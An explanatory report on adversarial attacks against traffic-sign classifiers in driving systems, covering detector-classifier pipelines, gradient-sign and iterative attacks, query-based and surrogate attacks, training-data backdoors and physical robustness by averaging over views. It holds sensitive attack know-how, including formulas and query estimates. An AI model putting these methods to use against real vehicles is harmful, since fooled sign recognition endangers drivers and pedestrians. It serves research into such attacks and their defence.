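# Attacks on the classifier in camera-based driving systems, and how the split between detector and classifier exposes it

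## How a driving system finds an object and then decides what it is

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) uses a camera to find road signs and reports their meaning to the driver through the dashboard or to the software that controls speed and braking. It reached production cars in 2008, when it read only speed limits, and is now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least thirteen offer it.

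To read a sign, a driving system has to find it in a large, cluttered image and then work out which of several dozen or several hundred signs it is. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) call the first task detection and the second classification in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They add that other sensors cannot make up for a mistake, because only the camera picks up what a sign shows. With traffic lights, the system likewise has to find the lamp housing and then work out which colour is lit.

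Many camera-based systems use two separately trained neural networks, a detector and a classifier. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. The detector finds objects and draws a box around each, and the classifier assigns the contents of a box one label from a fixed list. This division has practical advantages, but it also makes the classifier a small, self-contained program that an attacker with a copy or a good imitation of it can work on separately. Most of the attacks that Pavlitska and colleagues surveyed targeted classifiers.

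### One frame, from pixels to a label

In a 1280 by 720 pixel frame from a camera behind the windscreen, a stop sign some way ahead might cover about 40 by 40 pixels, less than 0.2% of the image.

The detector runs first. For the sign, it outputs a bounding box, a rectangle given by two opposite corners, here (820, 240) and (860, 280). It also outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1, say 0.9, which is higher when there is stronger evidence that the box holds a sign. The system drops boxes that score below a threshold. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) use a threshold of 0.5 for Edge-TSR, a sign-reading system they built to run on a small computer on a car's dashboard.

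Engineers measure how well a detector places a box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted box shares with the true one divided by the area the two cover together. If both boxes are 40 by 40 pixels and the predicted one is 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels, the combined area is 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000 pixels, and the IoU is 0.6. A perfect box scores 1, and a box that misses the sign entirely scores 0.

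The system then cuts the box out of the frame. Edge-TSR first widens it by 20% of its size on every side, so the 40-pixel box becomes 56 pixels across. The margin gives the classifier some of the sign's surroundings and makes a slightly misplaced box less harmful. Next, the system resizes the crop, because the classifier expects an input of fixed dimensions. *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) describes a pipeline built to test attacks, in which the classifier's input is 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the classifier receives 3,072 numbers and nothing else from the original frame.

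The classifier uses those numbers to compute one raw score, called a logit, for every label on its list. Suppose the list has only three labels, and the logits are 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit 45" and 1 for "yield". A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. The three powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so "stop" gets 84.4%, "speed limit 45" gets 11.4% and "yield" gets 4.2%. The classifier picks the label with the highest probability.

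A classifier with a fixed list of labels returns one of them even when the crop shows a pizza advertisement. The main warning that something is wrong is a low confidence score for the top label. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore discard any crop for which that score falls below a threshold, treating it as a false alarm from the detector. *DARTS* (2018), the full-length version of their work, describes the same threshold.

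A single frame is rarely enough to identify a sign from a moving car, because blur and glare can make the label change from one frame to the next. Edge-TSR tracks each sign across frames and keeps the labels from the last five frames on which the classifier ran. It locks a label once that label has appeared often enough with a high enough average confidence. After that, one frame with a different label does not change the label it reports.

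### Three designs

The sequence above is a **separate-classifier pipeline**, in which a detector crops the object and a second, independently trained network labels the crop. The detector can use almost any method. Sitawarin and colleagues used the circle Hough transform, a geometric method that predates deep learning and finds circles among the edges in an image. Edge-TSR uses YOLOv8, a modern neural detector, but trains it only to find signs, not to tell one type from another. A second network, ResNet-50, then sorts the crops into 41 types of Indian sign.

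A **two-stage detector** does both jobs inside one network. The standard example is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). Its convolutional layers apply small filters across the whole frame and produce a coarse grid of features, which are numerical descriptions of what lies around each position. A small sub-network then slides over the grid. At each position it scores nine reference boxes, or anchors, of different sizes and proportions for "objectness" and outputs a correction to each one's edges. A typical grid has about 2,400 positions, and so about 21,600 anchors, from which the system can keep as few as 300 proposals per image. In training, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.7 and as background if its best IoU is below 0.3. An anchor with the overlap of 0.6 from the example above would ordinarily count as neither, and training would ignore it.

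The labelling half of the network uses the earlier design from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). For each proposal, the network takes the part of the feature grid inside the box and pools it, keeping the largest value in each cell of a 7-by-7 grid, so that every proposal ends up the same size. A set of final layers, the class head, turns the pooled features into softmax probabilities over all the object classes plus "background", and also refines the box. The training error is the sum of a label error and a box error. The label error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct class. It is 0.17 for the stop sign at 84.4%, and would be 1.33 at 26.5%. The box error measures how far the predicted edges are from the true ones, and is omitted for background regions, which have no true box.

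A class head that works from pooled features gets information from the surrounding road scene, whereas a separate classifier gets only the cropped pixels, including the margin around the object. In one of the networks that Ren and colleagues used, each feature can draw on an area 228 pixels across, far wider than the stop sign in the example.

A **one-stage detector** works without proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, the best-known family. The first version shrinks the frame to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7-by-7 grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it. For the stop sign, that cell is in the fifth column and third row. Every cell outputs two boxes, a confidence for each, and one set of class probabilities. Redmon and colleagues define the confidence as the probability that an object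 is present multiplied by the IoU between the predicted and the true box. At run time there is no true box to compare with, so the network outputs a single number that it has been trained to match to that product. If the object probability is 0.9 and the IoU 0.6, the confidence should be 0.54, and multiplying by a class probability of 84.4% gives a final score of 0.46 for "stop". The network does all of this in one pass, and ran at 45 frames per second on the hardware of the time.

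The designs differ in the examples they need and in the mistakes that count against them.

| Part | Trained on | Scored for |
|---|---|---|
| Detector in a separate-classifier pipeline | Whole road images with boxes, often with a single class, "sign" | Missed signs, false boxes, badly placed boxes |
| Separate classifier | Cropped signs with labels | Wrong labels |
| Two-stage detector | Whole images with boxes and labels | Wrong boxes and wrong labels together |
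| One-stage detector | Whole images with boxes and labels | Wrong boxes and wrong labels together |

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, it summarises the share of reported boxes that are correct as the detector reports more of the real objects, then averages the results over all classes. mAP@50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The usual score for a classifier is accuracy, the share of crops that get the correct label.

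Three datasets recur in the research on attacks. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) holds 51,840 cropped images of German signs in 43 classes (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, *Man vs. Computer*, 2012). LISA covers American signs in 47 categories, of which researchers mostly use the 16 most common (*Adversarial Universal Stickers*, 2025). COCO is a general collection of 328,000 photographs covering 91 types of everyday object (Lin, Maire and colleagues, *Microsoft COCO*, 2014). A detector trained on COCO can report only one kind of road sign, the stop sign.

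In the 2011 GTSRB final, the best entry labelled 99.46% of the cropped sign images correctly, compared with 98.84% for the human test subjects, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*. Those figures are for signs that had already been found and neatly cropped. Mishra and colleagues tested three recent systems that both detect and classify signs, first on selected still images and then on the raw video from which the stills came. On the video, mAP@50 fell by 20 to 30 percentage points for each system. The two parts of their own system also degraded at different rates. Its mAP@50 was 73% overall but 57% on unlit rural roads, while the precision of its labels fell only from 75% to 68%.

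Papers use "two-stage" in two ways. Wang and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) follow the standard usage and call Faster R-CNN a "two-stage" detector. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, use the term for a separate-classifier pipeline, in which a single-class detector is followed by a classifier that labels each region. An attack result against one design need not hold for the other, so this report uses "two-stage detector" only for a single network of the Faster R-CNN kind, whatever term a cited paper uses. Either kind of detector can also serve as the first half of a separate-classifier pipeline, which is defined by its independently trained second network.

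### Why engineers keep the classifier separate

The main reason is a shortage of examples. Countries have many types of sign, and some rarely appear on the road. Stallkamp and colleagues recorded about ten hours of driving and collected 70 classes, then dropped 27, largely because too few physical signs of those types had appeared. The shortage is worse for detectors, because training one takes whole road scenes with a box drawn around every sign. The companion dataset for detection, the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, has 900 images and sorts its signs into three categories. *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning* (2020) first tried to use all 43 classes in that data, but many had fewer than 20 examples, so it used four broad groups instead: prohibitory, mandatory, danger and stop.

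A separate classifier avoids much of this. The detector can learn what signs have in common from all the examples at once, and the classifier can learn the fine distinctions from crops, which are easier to collect and synthesise. *Road images augmentation with synthetic traffic signs using neural networks* (2021) describes such a system, with a detector of the Faster R-CNN type and a classifier that sorts 64-by-64 crops into 205 classes. One version classifies rare signs separately by matching them against an index of artificial examples. Zimmer and colleagues make the more general point that a single network is efficient when there are few classes but performs worse as the number grows.

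Differences between national sign sets are another reason to separate the classifier from the detector. The datasets that Pavlitska and colleagues list have 43 classes for Germany, 62 for Belgium, 47 for the United States and 221 for China. A manufacturer selling in several of these markets could in principle keep one detector and change only the classifier.

The split also saves computation, because a large classifier needs far less of it to process a few small crops than a full frame. On Edge-TSR's hardware, each crop takes about 20 milliseconds, so classification takes almost no time on a road without signs. That time rises with the number of signs. The busiest frames in the test videos held 11, which would take about 220 milliseconds for classification alone.

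The last advantage of separating the detector from the classifier is that one can be replaced without rebuilding the other, but this has limits. When Mishra and colleagues added Edge-TSR's tracking, label-smoothing and filtering steps to a rival detector, its mAP@50 fell from 70% to 56%, partly because a rule written for Edge-TSR relabelled 13% of the detector's boxes as unknown.

Researchers have long argued against separating the detector from the classifier. Redmon and colleagues objected that pipelines of separately trained parts are slow and hard to optimise, and Girshick found that training the label and the box together gave better results than training them in stages. Mishra and colleagues accept a similar drawback in their separated system. Under a stricter test of box placement, it scored 45.8% against 48.3% for the best single network, and they attribute the gap to a detector that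 never learns from the detailed labels. But it had the best labelling accuracy of the systems they compared on video, 75.3% against 72.9%. This modest gain depended on the label-smoothing step as well as on the separation.

### Adversarial examples and three attack goals

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong output, usually while a person would still read it correctly. The alteration, called a perturbation, may be a faint change to every pixel or a visible sticker. In the example above, raising the logit for "speed limit 45" from 2 to 5 and leaving the other two unchanged is enough to change the reported label from "stop" to "speed limit 45", because softmax then gives "speed limit 45" 72% and "stop" 27%. Attackers who know the model's weights can calculate which pixel changes shift the logits fastest, while others have to estimate them. A confidence threshold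 gives limited protection, because an attacker can also aim for high confidence. Sitawarin and colleagues started with a harmless circular logo that their classifier labelled "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, low enough for the pipeline to reject it. After they altered the logo, the classifier labelled it "stop" with a confidence of 1.0.

Attackers can want three different things from such an input:

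- A **misclassification attack** leaves the object detected but gives it a wrong label. Pavlitska and colleagues reproduce the best-known case, a stop sign with black and white stickers that a classifier trained on LISA labels as a 45 speed limit. An untargeted attack settles for any wrong label, while a targeted one aims for a particular label and is harder to carry out.
- A **hiding attack** stops a real sign from being reported. A driver passes a 25 mph sign near a school, and the dashboard shows nothing.
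- An **appearing attack** makes the system report a sign that is not there. A poster beside an open road registers as a stop sign, and a car that acts on the report brakes in moving traffic.

In a separate-classifier pipeline, an attack on the classifier can achieve all three goals, even though the last two sound like attacks on the detector. The altered logo was an appearing attack that didn't target the detector. The circle finder would have boxed any round object, and the false stop sign came entirely from the classifier's label. An attack on the classifier can also hide a real sign by pushing its winning score below the threshold. The pipeline then discards the crop as a false alarm, even though the detector found the sign.

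## What access to the classifier gives an attacker

In August 2017, several news sites reported on the altered stop sign mentioned earlier, which a classifier labelled as a 45 mph speed limit. Security Intelligence wrote that attackers "would need to access the classifier" before they could design such a sign. Autoblog wrote that attackers could get around this by approximating the classifier from the feedback the car's system gives.

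Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) did assume white-box access in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, the paper behind these stories, meaning the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights. They defended this assumption by arguing that an attacker who can probe a system can usually work out a similar model from its responses, and that a designer who wants a defence to hold should plan for the strongest attacker. The press wrongly presented this condition of the experiment as a requirement for the attack.

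The researchers also had no access to the classifier in any car. They found no public classifier for American signs and trained their own on 4,597 LISA images of 17 kinds of sign. It was a small network, with three convolutional layers and one further layer, and it labelled 91% of the test images correctly. Edelstein was wrong to write, in *Researchers Fool Self-Driving Cars With Stickers on Street Signs*, that they had examined the programs cars use. According to UC San Diego, the researchers acknowledged in an online FAQ that real self-driving cars might not be vulnerable.

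An attacker who has a classifier's weights can design a sign that fools that classifier. Whether an attacker with less access can do the same depends on what the attack uses the weights for.

### The gradient and the sign method

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce a loss, such as the label error −log *p* described earlier. To adjust them, the training program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For a 32-by-32 colour crop, this gradient has 3,072 numbers. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes them all in one backward pass through the network.

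In the earlier example, the classifier assigned the stop sign probabilities of 84.4% for "stop", 11.4% for "speed limit 45" and 4.2% for "yield". The loss for the correct label, "stop", is 0.17. The loss's rate of change with respect to each logit is that label's probability, minus 1 if the label is the correct one. This gives −0.156 for "stop", +0.114 for "speed limit 45" and +0.042 for "yield", so the loss rises if the "stop" logit falls or either of the others rises. Backpropagation uses these three numbers to calculate the loss's rate of change with respect to every pixel value.

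Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this gradient into an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, J the loss and ∇ₓ J the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, ε. If the only limit is that no value may change by more than ε, and the loss is close to linear over that distance, this change increases the loss the most.

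On photographs, the method can work with an ε too small to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph. On GoogLeNet's number scale, 0.007 is the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they used a much larger ε of 0.25, but people can still read the altered digits. This raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The deeper network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%.

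The iterated form takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xᵢ, y)))

The clip function keeps every pixel value within ε of where it started and inside the valid range. Both formulas are untargeted, since they use only the correct label. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label, t, and reverses the sign, so that each step reduces the loss for t:

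xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(xᵢ, t)))

With "speed limit 45" as the target, the loss in the stop-sign example starts at −log 0.114, or 2.17. Its rates of change are +0.844 for "stop", −0.886 for "speed limit 45" and +0.042 for "yield". The attacker now wants to reduce the loss, so the step lowers "stop" and "yield" and raises only "speed limit 45". The untargeted step would have raised "yield" as well.

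*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the targeted version, with the classifier's least likely label as the target. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains the choice using two similar dog breeds. An untargeted attack may only change the label from husky to malamute, which is easy and fairly harmless. An untargeted attack on signs would also succeed if it changed the label from one warning sign to another, though this might not affect how a car drives.

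### A worked example with 1,024 pixels

A linear classifier shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the weights. Suppose it takes a 32-by-32 grey image, with 1,024 pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and chooses between "stop" and "speed limit 45". It multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results and a constant. The total is the margin by which "stop" beats "speed limit 45", which is 2.0 for this image. If the margin falls below zero, the label changes to "speed limit 45".

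An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.2 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the margin by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so all 1,024 changes together lower it by 2.048, to −0.048, and the label becomes "speed limit 45".

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can change every pixel by 0.2 in a random direction. Each change moves the margin by 0.002, but about half move it the wrong way. The total shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.002 × √1,024 = 0.064. The required shift of 2.0 is 31 standard deviations from that average, so in practice random changes of this size will never flip the label. For a typical random change to shift the margin by 2.0, each pixel would have to change by 6.25, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

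Knowing the weights therefore gives the attacker a 32-fold advantage (2.048 / 0.064), which is the square root of the number of pixels. The advantage grows with image size, reaching about 55-fold for a colour crop with 3,072 values.

The square root also appears in more general results. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier withstands random noise roughly √*d* times as large as the smallest change that alters its label, where *d* is the number of input values. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends this to non-linear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface on which two labels tie, is nearly flat.

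Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can find the best change, but only within *m* randomly chosen directions out of *d*. This attacker needs a change about √(*d*/*m*) times the smallest harmful one. With 256 directions out of 1,024, that is only twice as large. When they tested four image networks with *m* as low as one hundredth of *d*, the average results were within 10% of the formula. An attacker can therefore do far better than chance without complete control over an image or complete knowledge of a classifier.

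The linear example is simpler than a neural network because its weights are the same for every image, whereas a network's gradient changes with the image. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, devised a way to divide a straight line between two images into the exact stretches on which a network behaves linearly. They found more non-linearity in the direction of an attack than in random directions. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of their method, that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. It doesn't contradict the finding of Fawzi and colleagues, because a boundary can be nearly flat even if the scores change unevenly on the way to it. The non-linearity also helps explain why attackers recompute the gradient after every small step.

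With more than two labels, each rival label has its own margin, and a change that narrows one may widen another. Real weights differ in size, so some pixels matter much more than others, and a pixel that is already black can't get darker. On a real road, the attacker can change only the surface of the sign, and the change has to survive printing, distance and weather.

### From full knowledge to none

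The table ranks the kinds of access by how directly they give the attacker a gradient. Influence over the training data comes last because the attacker acts before the classifier exists and may never need a gradient.

| Access | What the attacker can compute | Main cost | Possible route in a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact gradient | Obtaining the model | An open model, a computer from a bought car, a supplier |
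| Output scores | An estimate of the gradient | Many queries | Developer tools or an opened camera unit |
| Labels only | Where one label gives way to another | Usually more queries than with scores | The dashboard display |
| Surrogate model | The exact gradient of a similar model | Training the surrogate, and a weaker effect on the target | Public sign images, with or without labels from the car |
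| Training data | A planted response to a chosen mark | Access before or during training | A supplier of data or trained models |

Black-box attacks are fairly common. Of the 19 attacks on sign recognition that Pavlitska and colleagues list, eight used only white-box access, eight used only black-box access, and three used both. For all 19, the model they list as attacked or imitated is a research network, not one taken from a car.

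### Weights: open models and bought cars

With the weights, an attacker can run each step of an attack on a small classifier in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. Getting the weights is the harder part, but some are public. The team that made the 2017 stop sign pointed out, in a comment on Light Blue Touchpaper's *Three Paper Thursday*, that it had released its trained models along with the attack code. Apollo, an open-source driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, includes trained networks for traffic lights. One finds the lights and another labels each crop by colour, so anyone can study a separate classifier of this kind. A carmaker that lightly retrains a public model gives attackers a head start, although the retraining changes the weights.

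"Model extraction" can mean either copying a model's file out of a device or reconstructing the model from its outputs. The second, also called model stealing, produces a surrogate rather than the original weights.

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes tests on a Model S. After gaining control of the driver-assistance computer, the team studied the network that detects rain from camera images. They fed it altered images and used its output score to search for one that would start the wipers in dry weather. They also placed small marks on a road that made the software detect a lane where there was none.

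This shows that a determined owner can reach the networks in a car and query them directly, but it is limited evidence about sign classifiers. The researchers studied one car model with its software at the time, and they targeted its detection of rain and lane markings. They did not publish an extracted sign classifier. Breaking in took specialist skill and a chain of software flaws, and Tesla said it had already fixed the main flaw before the researchers reported their work. An attacker who copies a network's file may still have to decrypt it and work out how a program compiled for one chip corresponds to the network's layers.

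An attacker might also get the classifier through a supplier. Carmakers often buy camera units from outside firms, so an employee of one of these firms, or someone who breaks into its computers, could obtain a model used by several brands. This is an inference from how the industry buys parts, not a documented attack.

### Scores and labels: learning by asking

An attacker without the weights may still be able to submit images and read the scores. In the linear example, the attacker can find a pixel's weight by changing that pixel slightly and measuring how much the margin changes. Recovering every weight takes 1,025 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel, and gives the attacker the same knowledge as copying the file.

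Attacking a neural network takes more queries, because the attacker has to estimate a new gradient at each step. Ten steps on a crop with 3,072 values would take 30,730 queries by this method. Attackers reduce the number by changing many pixels at once. In simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), the attacker shifts the whole image slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses. This gives a rough estimate of the gradient from two queries, whatever the image's size, and averaging several estimates makes it more accurate.

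Other attacks search at random instead of using the gradient. Pavlitska and colleagues describe one that changes square blocks of the image at random positions. They also report an attack that uses SPSA against a classifier for German signs. In both cases the researchers tested only digital images.

If the system returns only a label, most small changes to the image leave the output unchanged, but a tiny change can flip the label of an image very close to the decision boundary. In the linear example, the attacker can find such an image by blending a "stop" image with a "speed limit 45" image and repeatedly halving the gap between a blend with one label and a blend with the other. If the two original images have margins of +2 and −2, 11 queries are enough to get within 0.002 of the boundary. Raising a single pixel by 0.2 then gives the label "stop" if its weight is positive and "speed limit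 45" if it is negative. After another 1,024 queries, the attacker knows the sign of every weight, which is all the sign method requires.

In this idealised case, then, an attacker needs about 1,035 queries with labels alone, only slightly more than the 1,025 needed with scores. But a real network has a curved decision boundary and a gradient that varies in size from pixel to pixel, so an attack that uses only labels usually takes many more queries than one that uses scores.

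A production car also gives its owner labels, through the dashboard. But for each query, the attacker then has to put an image in front of the camera and wait for the display. At an assumed five seconds each, 1,035 queries would take almost an hour and a half, and 30,730 would take nearly 43 hours. The attacker also has little control over the exact pixels that reach the classifier. Camera noise alone could be larger than the effect of changing one pixel, and a system that combines several frames, as Edge-TSR does, may hide a brief change in the label.

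Query attacks are even harder against a moving vehicle. *Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2021) points out that such methods must repeat a full search for every new image, which makes them difficult to run while the scene is changing. An attacker who has bought a car can avoid this by doing the search in a garage and using the result on the road.

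### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker can train a surrogate, a model of their own that does the same job as the target, and attack that instead of estimating the target's gradient. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, they can compute its gradient exactly. The attack transfers if the resulting image also fools the target.

Transfer is possible because different classifiers often use similar patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different architectures or training images often fail on the same adversarial example. The linear example shows why a rough imitation can be enough. Suppose the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for 75% of the pixels. Three quarters of the changes then lower the target's margin and one quarter raise it, so the net shift is 1.024, half of 2.048. That is too little to flip the label, but it is still 16 times the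 random attacker's typical shift. The attacker can make up the difference by moving each pixel by 0.4 instead of 0.2.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) tested the idea on road signs. The target was a classifier for the 43 classes of GTSRB, and the attacker could see only its labels. The attacker started with 500 or 1,000 sign images and trained a surrogate on them, using the target's labels. The attacker then used the surrogate's gradients to alter those images in ways that quickly changed the surrogate's output. The attacker got the target's labels for the altered images, added them to the collection and trained the surrogate again, for six rounds in all.

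The surrogates trained from 1,000 images were only 71.42% accurate, well below a good sign classifier. Yet adversarial images computed on an even less accurate surrogate, which started from 500 images, transferred to the target at least as well. An attacker needs a surrogate whose gradient points in a useful direction, which is easier to get than one that classifies signs accurately.

Each round of this procedure adds new images for the target to label, so the number of queries grows quickly. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reduced the number of queries by sampling only some of the new images. With 800 queries per target, the attack achieved misclassification rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. These were general machine-learning services that return a clean answer to a digital input, so the same 800 queries might achieve much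 less through a car's camera.

An attack computed on one model often works less well on another. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial digits on a network they had trained to resist such attacks, then tried them on an ordinary network. The ordinary network got 40.9% of them wrong, compared with 89.4% when the digits were computed on it directly. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017), Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues designed stickers to hide a stop sign from YOLO, a one-stage detector. The stickers also worked on the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN, but less well. The researchers expected that computing the attack on several models at once would help it transfer to others.

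A surrogate classifier is the easiest kind of access to obtain, because an attacker can train one on public sign images without touching the target. Collecting labels from a purchased car could make the surrogate behave more like that car's classifier. Only tests on production cars can show how well attacks developed on a surrogate transfer to them.

### Training data and backdoors

An attacker who can influence training can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that links a chosen label to a chosen mark, called the trigger. In the simplest version, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with the trigger to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained model handles ordinary signs correctly but reports a speed limit sign whenever a stop sign carries the trigger.

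Evtimov and colleagues left attacks that tamper with the classifier out of their 2017 stop-sign study. They reasoned that anyone able to carry one out would already have enough control over the vehicle not to need altered signs. That is reasonable for an attacker who tampers with a finished car, but it doesn't apply to one who supplies training images or a trained model and never goes near the vehicle.

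Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described this supply-chain version in *BadNets*, which also appeared in August 2017. They trained a sign-reading network on American signs, with a small sticker as the trigger. The network labelled more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits, but its accuracy on ordinary signs barely changed, so the usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor. They also put a sticker on a real stop sign, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed limit. The network was a Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, so a backdoor doesn't depend on a separate classifier.

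The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained the American network to read Swedish signs, and the trigger still reduced the retrained network's accuracy by about 25 percentage points. A firm that buys a trained network and adapts it to another country's signs could inherit a weakness without knowing it.

Later studies made the poisoned images harder to spot. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used faint reflections, like those in a pane of glass, as the trigger and tested them on sign classifiers among others. Every poisoned image kept its correct label, so a person checking the labels would find no mistakes. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2022) targeted another part of the driving system, used ordinary roadside objects as triggers, and included tests on physical vehicles. In all three studies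 the researchers poisoned their own models. They showed that the method works once an attacker has reached the training process, but did not establish how hard it would be to reach a carmaker's.

### Why a cropped-sign classifier is easier to imitate

For an attacker who has to build a surrogate, a separate classifier looks like a much easier target than a whole driving system. The classifier in the earlier pipeline takes 3,072 numbers as input, while a 1280 by 720 colour frame contains 2,764,800, or 900 times as many. The classifier also gives the same crop the same label every time, whereas a driving system's output depends on earlier frames, where the detector places its boxes and how the car moves.

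Training images are also easier to find, because GTSRB has far more labelled crops than its companion dataset has road scenes. Each country standardises its sign designs, so a carmaker's private images of stop signs must look much like the public ones. The small network used in the 2017 stop sign attack reached 91% accuracy after training on fewer than 5,000 crops.

Yoon and colleagues targeted a larger part of the system, aiming to steer a simulated vehicle off course by altering its camera images. They used a public detector as a stand-in for the vehicle's own, and they had to train further networks to infer the vehicle's state from successive frames and to choose what the detector should falsely report. They also assumed that malicious software on the vehicle could change every frame directly, which would put an attacker in a much stronger position than someone who can only alter a sign.

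The conclusion that a classifier is easier to imitate than a complete driving system is an inference from the sizes of the inputs and datasets. None of these studies built surrogates for both a crop classifier and a complete driving system and compared the number of queries or the rate of transfer. The most direct measurement, the surrogate attack on GTSRB, also favoured the attacker because the target's training images and the attacker's starting images came from the same public collection, already cropped. A carmaker's classifier has private training data and may use different crop margins, image sizes and labels, and an attacker who can only watch the dashboard would have to guess all of these.

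## How a perturbation survives printing, distance and weather

The sign method produces a list of changes to one image file. To use them on a road, an attacker has to print or project them onto a sign, which a camera in a moving car then has to photograph. The classifier receives only what is left of the changes after these steps.

The linear classifier with 1,024 pixels shows how small a change in the image can defeat a perturbation. An attacker who knew its weights could flip the label by moving each pixel by 0.2, which lowered the "stop" margin by 2.048. Suppose the positive and negative weights are scattered at random over the image. If the crop is one pixel too far to the left, each change is multiplied by the neighbouring pixel's weight, and about half of the changes raise the margin instead of lowering it. The typical shift falls to 0.064, the same as for an attacker who changes pixels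 at random. If the sign is so far away that the camera averages each 2-by-2 block of pixels into one value, opposing changes within a block cancel, and the shift falls to about 0.51. In both cases the label stays "stop". An attack on a neural network usually loses less of its effect, because the network's filters combine neighbouring pixels, but misalignment and distance still weaken it.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), a revised version of the stop-sign paper discussed earlier, describes four obstacles. The first is changing viewing conditions. The distance and angle between camera and sign vary continuously, and so can the light, the weather and the dirt on the lens or the sign. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) likewise contrasts static digital patches with driving video, in which the sign's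 position and the image quality keep changing.

The second obstacle is the background. Digital attacks usually alter the whole image, but an attacker at the roadside controls only the surface of the sign. In the 56-pixel crop described earlier, the 40-pixel box around the sign makes up 51% of the area.

The third problem is that a camera may not register changes to a real object if they are as faint as those that fooled GoogLeNet. Finally, printers can't produce every colour a computer can specify, and they print others slightly wrong.

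### Averaging the loss over many views

To deal with changing views, the attacker stops optimising for a single image. They choose a range of conditions in which a camera might see the sign, and look for one perturbation that does well on average across all of them. The usual name for this is expectation over transformation (EOT):

δ* = argmin_δ E_T [ J(T(x + δ), t) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, x the image of the sign, t the label the attacker wants and J the loss for that label. T is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size or brightness. E_T is the average over the transformations the attacker has allowed for, and argmin_δ is the δ that minimizes this average.

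Suppose there are only three views, and the attacker is choosing between two perturbations. The first gives "speed limit 45" a probability of 95% from straight ahead but only 10% from the left and from the right. Its losses are 0.05, 2.30 and 2.30, an average of 1.55. The second gives 60% in all three views, for an average loss of 0.51. An attacker who optimized for the frontal image alone would choose the first perturbation. An attacker using EOT would choose the second because its average loss is lower, and "speed limit 45" would be the most likely class in all three views.

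An attacker can't compute the average over every view, so they estimate it from a sample. At each step, the program applies a few random transformations, computes the gradient for each result and averages the gradients. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, sampled four transformations per step, combining small changes in angle, size, brightness and contrast. A larger sample would have made the result more robust, but computing time would have grown in proportion.

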